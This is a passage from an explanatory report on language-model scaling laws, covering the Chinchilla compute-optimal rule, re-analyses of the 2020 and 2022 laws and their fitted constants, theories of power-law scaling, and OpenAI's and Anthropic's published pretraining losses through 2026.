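The gap between the two rules' model sizes also grows with compute. At $10^{21}$ FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model about 1.6 times as large as the 2022 rule does. Extrapolated to Gopher's compute, the 2020 rule gives about 485 billion parameters and the 2022 rule about 67 billion, a factor of seven.

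### Twenty tokens per parameter

If model size and data grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. In the DeepMind results this ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which became the study's best-known rule of thumb. Setting $D = 20N$ in $C = 6ND$ gives $C = 120N^2$, so a planner can find the model size by dividing the compute by 120 and taking the square root. A budget of $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would train a model of about 32 billion parameters on about 630 billion tokens.

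The team's own projections support the rule unevenly. The table shows the best number of tokens per parameter under each method.

| Model size | Training curves | Fixed compute | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

Under the fitted formula, the ratio of training tokens to parameters keeps rising with compute, because the exponent is 0.54 for data and 0.46 for model size. Over a long extrapolation, this difference changes the ratio substantially. *Agentic Large Language Models* therefore treats the ratio of 20 as an empirical calibration based on real runs rather than a consequence of the published constants. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their corrected constants are consistent with a ratio of about 20.

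The rule also held when researchers recounted the parameters in DeepMind's models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the reported model sizes differed by up to 15.2% from the sizes they calculated from the reported designs. They refitted the formula with three versions of the parameter counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

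The rule accounts only for training compute, so a company with many users may save compute overall by overtraining a smaller model. DeepMind's test model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model of 35 billion parameters could reach the same loss after about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but using it would take half as much per token. The smaller model would save compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users. Some developers have gone much further. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and nearly 1,900 training tokens per parameter.

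### What the formula predicts for Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind tested the new rule at full scale by training Chinchilla with roughly the compute it had used for Gopher. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as many tokens.

The published constants make it possible to estimate each model's loss. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens,

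$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(2.8 \times 10^{11})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(3 \times 10^{11})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993$$

The next table shows the same calculation for Chinchilla and two other large models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG. Other laboratories trained those two on different text, so their rows show the loss of models of the same size trained on DeepMind's data. The compute figures are $6ND$.

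| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

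The three larger models have almost the same predicted loss, even though one has three times as many parameters as another. Most of their avoidable loss comes from the data penalty, which a larger model would not reduce. Chinchilla has a slightly higher size penalty than these models but a much lower data penalty.

Chinchilla used about 17% more compute than Gopher by this count, but that explains little of the difference in predicted loss. With 1.2 trillion tokens, which would make the compute equal, Chinchilla's predicted loss would still be 1.94. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's is still lower, but the gap is only half as large.

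The formula also predicts that, for a given amount of compute, moderate changes in model size have little effect on loss. With the paper's rounded constants, the best size for Gopher's compute is about 32 billion parameters, less than half of Chinchilla's size. The predicted loss at that size is only about 0.006 lower than Chinchilla's.

### What the team measured

The DeepMind team compared Chinchilla and Gopher on the Pile, a public collection of many kinds of text. It measured loss in bits per byte of text instead of per token, which allows a fair comparison between models with different vocabularies. Chinchilla did better on every part of the collection. On general web pages, it scored 0.667 against Gopher's 0.691, an improvement of 3.5%. The formula gives an improvement of 2.8% on DeepMind's own text, or 1.3% with the corrected constants.

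Hoffmann and colleagues advised caution about these scores because Chinchilla had trained on far more text than Gopher, so it was more likely to have already seen some of the test passages. They gave more weight to benchmarks where they thought this was less of a problem, including MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

| Benchmark | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.5% |
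| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla gained more than 7 points over Gopher on MMLU, doing better in 51 of the 57 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four (college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic). It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they shared, despite being less than a seventh of its size. But its gains over Gopher ranged from more than 10 points on RACE-h to none on PIQA, and nobody could have worked out those differences from the predicted losses alone.

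The MMLU result also surprised forecasters. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best score any model would reach. Their average prediction was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla passed the later figure in March 2022. Much of the progress from Gopher to Chinchilla came from using a similar amount of compute differently, which a forecast based only on compute growth would have missed.

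Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than allocation. The team also used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and slightly changed the vocabulary and the mix of text. In a test on a model of 680 million parameters, the new optimiser and the more precise copy together clearly improved the results. Some of Chinchilla's advantage must therefore come from these changes, and the team didn't train a second Gopher with them to measure how much. The small test at $10^{21}$ FLOP is cleaner evidence for the allocation rule, because its two models had the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, but it is weaker evidence about very large runs.

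Running Chinchilla also takes about a quarter of the compute per token that Gopher needs, and much less memory.

### What the study revised and what it kept

The 2022 study replaced the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data. It kept the more basic finding that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models and datasets grow, and used it in the same way. Hoffmann and colleagues also agreed with Kaplan and colleagues that a laboratory should stop training a large model before its loss levels off, but they put the stopping point much later.

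For forecasters, the irreducible loss matters as much as the new allocation, because it makes the 2022 formula's forecasts for large runs quite different from those of the 2020 compute law. Under the 2020 law, ten times the compute lowers the total loss by 11%. In the 2022 formula, only the part above the irreducible 1.69 can shrink. If a laboratory allocates its compute optimally, that part falls as $C^{-0.15}$, or by about 30% for each tenfold increase. At Gopher's level of compute, it is only about 0.24, so ten times the compute would lower the total loss from 1.93 to 1.86, less than 4%.

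The new formula also avoids the contradiction in the 2020 laws, where the predicted loss eventually fell below the limit set by the amount of available text. The formula used to find the best split between model size and data also includes the data penalty, so the predicted loss can never fall below that limit.

### Limits of the evidence

The team had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and no tests at intermediate scales. DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost. Gopher's compute was nearly 200 times the largest budget in the fixed-compute experiments, so the recommended size for a model of that scale was a long extrapolation. Comparing Gopher and Chinchilla shows that 70 billion parameters was a better choice than 280 billion, but not whether it was better than 40 billion, the size given by the fitted formula.

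The team also saw signs that the trend isn't a perfect power law. When it fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest runs along the frontier of lowest loss, the lines had different slopes. The best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute, and the team warned that it might still be overestimating the best size for large models. It left this curvature out of its main analysis. The curvature also helps explain why the fitted formula gives a smaller optimal model size than the other two methods. The fitting procedure gives less weight to runs that fit badly, which here were mostly the small ones, so the formula follows the larger runs more closely.

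All the runs used to fit the laws used less than one full pass of the training text, so the results don't show what happens when a laboratory has to repeat its data. Even Chinchilla went through the Wikipedia part of its text more than three times. The team projected from its training curves that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many as Chinchilla used, and forecasters soon began to ask whether enough text existed. The team expected larger datasets to help only if the text was of high quality.

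According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), DeepMind never released the raw data from its fixed-compute runs, so outside researchers have had to check the results using 245 data points that Besiroglu and colleagues transcribed from the published graphs.

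## Repeat experiments, re-analyses and theory

The 2020 and 2022 studies both trained Transformers mostly on web text and fitted power laws to the losses, yet their recommended model sizes differ by a factor of seven at Gopher's compute budget. Other researchers have since explained most of this difference by changing one study's method into the other's, one step at a time. They have also refitted DeepMind's formula and corrected its constants.

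### Why the 2020 and 2022 studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which the earlier study had not matched to the length of each run. Their tests confirmed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but a higher loss doesn't by itself change the best split between model size and data. If the mismatch raised the loss of every run at a given budget by the same amount, the same model size would still be best.

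Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song proposed a simpler cause in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*: the 2020 study left embedding parameters out of its counts. The embedding table grows in proportion to the width of the model, while the rest of the model grows as the cube of width if its proportions stay the same. Pearce and Song fitted this relation to DeepMind's models:

$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}$$

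Here $N$ counts everything except embeddings. The formula gives these shares:

| Parameters without embeddings | Total parameters | Share in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 20 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 122 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 5% |
| 100 billion | 100.2 billion | 0.2% |

Leaving embedding parameters out of the count makes little difference for a frontier model, but many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters. In the smallest models almost all the parameters are embeddings, so the total grows only as $N^{1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of non-embedding parameters. The size penalty in the Chinchilla formula then falls as $N^{-\alpha/3}$ instead of $N^{-\alpha}$, and the exponent relating the best model size to compute changes from $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ to $\beta/(\alpha/3+\beta)$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$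 are equal, it rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

The 2020 models spanned the range between the two extremes, so Pearce and Song simulated that range. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate training curves for 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, then left embeddings out of the parameter count and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 paper. So even if the Chinchilla formula were exactly right, a team that left out embeddings and trained models of the sizes used in 2020 would have found roughly the 2020 exponent.

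They also trained five tiny models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without. Switching from a single schedule per model to six run lengths with matched schedules raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation requires it to fall. The experiment is weak evidence on its own because these models processed just 16 tokens at a time.

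Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, ran a much larger test, analysing more than 900 training runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text. They started with the 2020 method and corrected it one step at a time, recording the exponent for the best model size each time.

| Method | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
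|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also matching the decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The series starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw runs gave 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 with their adjustment for batch size.

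The last layer turns the model's final internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the 2020 models it apparently shared one table with the embeddings, so this is the same omission that Pearce and Song identified. Looking up a token's row in the table takes almost no computation, but the last layer multiplies by the whole table for every token, and the 2020 count left out that computation. For Porian and colleagues' models, the old count is 8% too low at the largest size and 94% too low at the smallest.

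In the 2020 experiments, the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size. The smallest models should have finished training before then, but they needed extra tokens to get through the warm-up. This made the estimate of the best number of tokens too high at low compute budgets. The best number therefore seemed to grow slowly as compute increased, and most of the added compute seemed to belong in larger models. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

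The batch size used in 2020 caused a similar problem, since it left small compute-optimal models with only a few hundred training steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size. With these corrections, the best ratio on RefinedWeb stayed between 14 and 16 tokens per parameter, whereas the reproduction of the 2020 method had given ratios from 8 to 1,536.

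The final row of the table uses a constant learning rate, so the fair comparison for tuning is with the warm-up row. On that basis, the counting, warm-up and tuning corrections lower the RefinedWeb exponent by about 0.13, 0.10 and 0.10, though these shares might differ if the corrections were applied in another order. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowers the exponent by only 0.03. It also lowers the loss, and does so more at larger budgets, which may be why the decay explanation seemed convincing.

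When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but went back to the 2020 parameter count and warm-up, they got 0.717, very close to the published 0.73. Kaplan and colleagues' adjustment had apparently dealt with most of the tuning problem, and the rest of the gap came from counting and warm-up. The evidence therefore favours the missing parameters as the largest cause and warm-up as the next, and there is strong evidence against decay. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the result towards that ratio. They think this unlikely, and the settings also worked on a second dataset without retuning.

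In the reproduction of the 2020 rule, a straight line fitted the results almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998 on one dataset and 0.999 on the other, no worse than the final corrected fits. All three faults affected small runs most, so they changed the line's slope without adding much curvature. A planner could not have detected the faults from how closely the rule fitted the data.

The 2020 law for loss held up better, partly by luck. The long warm-up and the large batches each raised the loss of small runs by up to 0.5, which on their own would have made loss seem to fall faster with compute than it does. But the 2020 team also undercounted the compute of those runs. Porian and colleagues found that the two errors nearly cancel, so the flawed method's curve of lowest loss against compute almost overlaps the corrected one.

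The two papers also seemed to disagree about how steeply loss falls with compute. The raw 2020 exponent is 0.057, while DeepMind's formula implies 0.155, or 0.178 with corrected constants. The DeepMind figures describe only the loss above the irreducible level. Pearce and Song generated data from the DeepMind formula and fitted it using the 2020 method, which has no term for irreducible loss, excludes embeddings and uses small models. They got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

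### The corrected Chinchilla constants

DeepMind's three methods had produced slightly different recommendations, with the fitted formula disagreeing with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the way the formula had been fitted. They took a scatter plot from the paper's PDF, read each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot, and estimated its loss to within about 0.01 from the dot's colour. This gave them 245 runs, of which they excluded five that had unusually high losses and very little text per parameter. Fitting DeepMind's formula to the other 240 gave $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

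DeepMind's program averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains the narrow error ranges, because each refit to a random sample of runs barely moved from its starting point. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range for the exponent as narrow as 0.454 to 0.455 would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own 80% range spans about 0.05, roughly fifty times as much.

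DeepMind's paper also introduced error by rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding raises the data penalty by about 13%. For Gopher, it raises the penalty from 0.22 to 0.25, an increase more than half as large as the model's size penalty of 0.05.

The corrections strengthened the case for DeepMind's practical advice. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the corrected one implies about 20, in line with the other two methods and with the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. But for runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

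The individual constants are even less certain. The estimate of 2,085 for $B$, for example, has a standard error of 1,293. When the team put the five outliers back, $B$ rose to 12,530, the data exponent to 0.452 and the irreducible loss to 1.89, but the exponent for the best model size stayed at 0.51. Changes in one constant offset changes in another, but only near the range of the fitted data. The table applies all three versions to three models.

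| Parameters and tokens | DeepMind's unrounded constants | Corrected constants | Corrected, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| 1 trillion, 20 trillion | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.94 |

For a small model of the kind DeepMind used in its fits, the predictions agree to two decimal places. For the largest model they span 0.15, which is more than the improvement from the second row to the third under any of the three versions. Statisticians call it a Rashomon effect when quite different models fit the same data about equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the term to scaling laws. Two months after the Chinchilla paper, a forum post, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, had already pointed out that the 2020 and 2022 laws behave alike within a certain range and very differently far beyond it.

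Schaeffer and colleagues found mismatches in the model sizes DeepMind reported, but these made no meaningful difference to the advice. To test how wrong the parameter counts would have to be to change it, they deliberately distorted the counts in four ways and refitted the formula each time.

Multiplying every model's parameter count by the same factor changes the recommended ratio but leaves it constant as compute grows. Random noise in the counts mostly widens the uncertainty, though it also raises the ratio. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model distorts the results more, because it changes small models' counts by a much larger percentage than big ones'. With shifts of up to 40 million parameters either way, the fitted exponent for model size ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the recommended ratio changed as compute grew. Stretching or compressing the range of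 model sizes also made the ratio change with compute.

The group concludes that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla, which is fair for the kinds of error they found in the paper. But the test also shows how the 2020 study could go wrong, because leaving out embeddings affects small models most and so is close to the additive kind of error. The refits all use the transcribed data, so we can't tell from them whether another training recipe or body of text would give a ratio of 20.

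### How much the fitting choices matter

Besiroglu and colleagues could correct DeepMind's fit only because DeepMind's paper contained an unusually informative graph. Most papers give outsiders less to work with. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 reported a scaling law in numbers, but only 28 described how they fitted it, 19 provided analysis code and 17 released scores or trained models. Most papers that stated their number of data points used fewer than 50 for each law. Only 13 papers trained any model above 2 billion parameters, and most reported no meaningful test of the law they fitted.

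Li and colleagues then fitted scaling laws themselves, using the transcribed Chinchilla data, Porian and colleagues' runs and a new set of models of up to 1 billion parameters. They varied one decision at a time, and every decision they examined affected the law. The choice of which runs to include had the most worrying effect. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the law's recommended ratio was below 18 for budgets above $10^{22}$ FLOP. When they kept only runs with at least 22, the recommended ratio was above 22. A laboratory that designs its experiments around an expected ratio may therefore just reproduce its own expectation.

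The fitted constants can also depend on where the fitting program starts its search. On the Chinchilla data, a search that started from DeepMind's published constants ended close to them, even though a search from thousands of starting points found a closer fit.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) offer practical advice in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. According to *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), they found that estimates improve substantially when researchers also use losses from partway through training, and are generally most accurate when they come from models close in size to the target. Several small models can still be a better basis than one large one, because results vary randomly between runs. In refits by Li and colleagues, however, losses from partway through training only sometimes made the law more stable, and the benefit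 depended on other choices.

Lilian Weng, in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* (2026), describes the laws as fundamentally about how to divide compute between model size and data. A small error in an exponent changes that division. Suppose a laboratory knows that a model of 1 billion parameters should train on 20 billion tokens, and now has 1,000 times the compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size, so the laboratory multiplies its model's size by $1000^{0.51}$, or 34. With the original exponent of 0.46, it would multiply the size by 24. The table adds the 2020 exponent for comparison and uses the corrected constants to predict the loss for each exponent.

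| Exponent for model size | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 34 billion | 590 billion | 17 | 2.025 |
| 0.46 | 24 billion | 830 billion | 35 | 2.026 |
| 0.73 | 155 billion | 130 billion | 0.8 | 2.059 |

A difference of 0.05 in the exponent doubles the number of tokens per parameter but hardly affects the loss, because loss changes slowly near the best split. The laboratory that used 0.46 would waste about 3% of its compute. The one that used 0.73 could have reached the same loss with less than half the compute.

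*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* explains why the fixed-compute method's parabola fits are biased. The true curve of loss against model size is lopsided unless $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off. With noise-free data from the Chinchilla formula, and models from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, the method misses the best size by about 4%. The error is the same factor at every budget, so the exponent is correct but the recommended size is wrong.

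Real experiments can do worse, because teams don't know the best size in advance and often test a range that isn't centred on it. Applying the parabola method to Meta's published small runs gives a token count about 60% higher, for a budget of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, than fitting the whole formula directly. The estimated waste is tolerable for a company training a model of that size, at 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

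Planners can therefore tolerate considerable fitting error, as long as it is smaller than the error in the 2020 exponent. Forecasters can tolerate less, because they need to predict the loss itself, which depends heavily on the irreducible loss when they extrapolate far beyond the data. The irreducible loss is 1.69, 1.82 and 1.89 in the three fits above.

### Whether theory supports extrapolation

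Forecasters could extrapolate beyond existing measurements with more confidence if a good theory explained why the loss follows a power law and when it should stop doing so. Many proposed theories attribute the power law to some pattern in the training data.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives a geometric explanation, which relates the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data vary. Suppose the inputs lie on a surface of $d$ dimensions within a much larger space of possible inputs. Neighbouring examples in a training set of $D$ examples are then about $D^{-1/d}$ apart. The model has to fill the gaps between them, so if its error is proportional to the size of the gaps, the error also falls as $D^{-1/d}$. (If the relationship being learned is smoother, the exponent is a larger multiple of $1/d$.) With ten dimensions, halving the gaps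 takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many examples. This would explain why measured exponents are so small. The power law continues for as long as the data keep the same number of dimensions at finer and finer detail, and the losses of models that capture only coarser detail can't show whether they do.

Eric Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start instead from separate skills that a model either has or lacks. It learns the most useful first. If the skill ranked $k$ matters on a share of occasions proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, then after learning the first $n$ skills the model still loses

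$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

up to a constant. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$ and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Each skill could appear suddenly and the total would still fall smoothly. The theory justifies extrapolation only if rare skills follow the same pattern of usefulness as common ones, and nobody can check this for skills that no model has yet learned.

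Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether the loss can follow a power law when the data do not. They linked 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 connections, generated random walks from point to point, and trained two-layer Transformers to predict the next point. Nothing in this task follows a power law, since no point is far more common than the rest and the influence of earlier steps fades exponentially.

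The loss still followed power laws, with exponents averaging 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve with the same number of constants had a squared error about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data. The power law for data is not very surprising, because a program that only counted how often each point follows each other point would have an excess loss that falls as $1/D$, by the ordinary statistics of averaging.

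Power laws may therefore be a common result of learning to predict sequences, which gives some reason to expect the next model to follow one too. It also makes a power law weak evidence for either Bahri and colleagues' account of language or Michaud and colleagues', since power laws appear without the structure that those accounts rely on. The kind of data does affect the exponent for model size, which changed steadily when the researchers trained on text from simpler and simpler language models. The exponent for dataset size stayed near 0.5.

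Barkeshli and colleagues also criticise the Chinchilla formula itself. In their experiments it often fitted the data significantly worse than other methods, and it conflicts with theoretical results for some simple models. They prefer to estimate losses between the measured runs with a small neural network and then fit power laws to the best points. They also report preliminary evidence that a different way of setting a model's initial weights and learning rates makes better use of parameters, in which case the best number of tokens per parameter would not stay constant as compute grows.

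Some theories do give exponents that match the fits. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, argues that language models have to store many more features than their width allows, so the features interfere with one another, which adds a loss inversely proportional to the width. Since parameters grow as the cube of width in models of fixed proportions, this part of the loss should fall as $N^{-1/3}$, an exponent close to the 0.34 and 0.35 of the Chinchilla fits. Porian and colleagues point to two theoretical papers that derive an exponent of exactly 0.5 for the best model size, one for a simple form of regression and the other for data from an idealised two-layer network. These matches make the 2022 split look less like an accident of DeepMind's setup. But the theorists knew the measured values when they wrote, and none of these theories gives the irreducible loss of real text. Researchers can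 calculate that loss exactly for the random-walk task because they know the probabilities that generate the walk, but nobody knows the equivalent probabilities for English.

Beren, drawing on experience of training models, lists practical conditions for smooth scaling. The text must contain ever rarer patterns that a model can still learn, the network must stay numerically stable as it grows, the optimiser must keep making progress, and the engineering must work at the new size. In Beren's view, smooth curves appeared only once researchers had removed the bottlenecks hiding them. A larger run can hit a new bottleneck, and neither the fitted curves nor the theories predict when.

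## Frontier models: losses predicted and losses observed

Neither theory nor a close fit guarantees that a scaling law will hold at larger scales, so the best test is to predict the loss of a very large run from small ones and then check it. OpenAI has described its GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 runs in these terms. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published the losses of a series of their models. Those figures show how fast loss has fallen over several years in which compute, data and training methods all changed, rather than how well it was predicted.

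### Predictions for single runs

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, four months after the first scaling laws, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The model has 175 billion parameters and took about 3,640 petaflop-days to train. Brown and colleagues plotted its loss alongside the losses of 13 smaller models, the smallest with about 100,000 parameters. The lowest loss at each level of compute followed

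$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

with C in petaflop-days, which gives 1.73 for GPT-3. The trend had continued for two more orders of magnitude with at most a slight departure from the power law.

The GPT-3 comparison was more a check after the event than a forecast, because OpenAI published the formula and the result together. GPT-3 also used less than 10,000 petaflop-days of training compute, the level at which Kaplan and colleagues expected two of their laws to contradict each other, so it could not test what happens there.

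GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a stricter test. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to small models trained with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the large run began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on code from its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. The formula predicted this loss "with high accuracy".

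If GPT-4 used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the largest of the small runs used about $2 \times 10^{21}$, slightly less than the biggest budget in DeepMind's fixed-compute experiments. A successful prediction across that 10,000-fold gap is the best single piece of evidence that loss is predictable. Outsiders can't examine it closely, though, because the report scales its compute axis so that GPT-4 equals 1 and gives neither the fitted constants nor the size of the error. Even a small error matters because loss changes slowly with compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a model whose loss is 1% higher than predicted performs like one trained with 18% less compute.

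OpenAI also tried to predict a test score. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the team found that the average of the negative logarithm of the pass rate fell roughly as a power law:

$$-\text{mean}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = aC^{-k}$$

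A smooth fall in this quantity can look like a sudden gain in ability. If it halves from 4.6 to 2.3 and again to 1.15, the typical pass rate rises from 1% to 10% to 32%.

The team set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The report's graph shows the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method can't predict success on problems that the small models never solve.

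One trend in the same report reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, the model is told how a bet turned out and must judge whether making it was sensible. A good bet can lose, and before GPT-4, more capable models had been misled by the outcome more often. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted one of its worst results.

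OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and in April it published a conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three people who had worked on the model. The team said they had set out about two years earlier to build a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, and believed they had done so in terms of effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods. They described predictable loss as a defining feature of the GPT models. Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, reports that the team thought of pretraining as compression and preferred loss to task benchmarks as its core measure. The team gave neither a predicted nor a measured loss for GPT-4.5.

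Each of the three accounts comes from the company that trained the model. A laboratory that missed its prediction would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, or could retune the run until it came closer to the curve, as the Baidu team did in 2017. The published successes therefore show that accurate prediction is possible at frontier scale, but they are weak evidence of how often it fails.

### The slowdown reports of 2024

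In November 2024 several news organisations reported that pretraining was yielding smaller improvements than before. The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall". OpenAI released Orion three months later as GPT-4.5.

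These reports contained no losses, so they didn't show whether the scaling laws had failed, though many people took them as evidence against the laws. "Slowing" could have meant that a model's loss was higher than the law predicted for its compute, that the loss matched the prediction but the improvement was too small to impress anyone, or that the company had not managed to complete a larger run. Only the first would count against the laws.

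The figures that OpenAI published two years later make the small improvement look ordinary. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91 and GPT-4.5 has 0.876, a reduction of just under 4%. If GPT-4.5 did have ten times GPT-4's effective compute, the 2020 compute law predicts a reduction of 11%. DeepMind's 2022 formula, which includes an irreducible loss, predicts only about 2%. The comparison is rough because DeepMind's formula describes a different mix of text, but a law with an irreducible loss would have predicted a modest gain.

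Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting faster returns from post-training and had no time to post-train a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI describes this as part of a wider pattern in which the training compute of the best models grew more slowly than one might have expected a year earlier. A scaling law predicts the loss at a given amount of compute, so if a company stops adding compute to pretraining, the law predicts that the loss will stay flat.

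### The losses published in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. He wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that disclosing them would help competitors, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures, and he proposed loss as a common metric for them. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

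The OpenAI figures below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary by overfeed.news, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The second article also lists the Anthropic figures. All the figures describe pretrained models before any post-training.

| OpenAI model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
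| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
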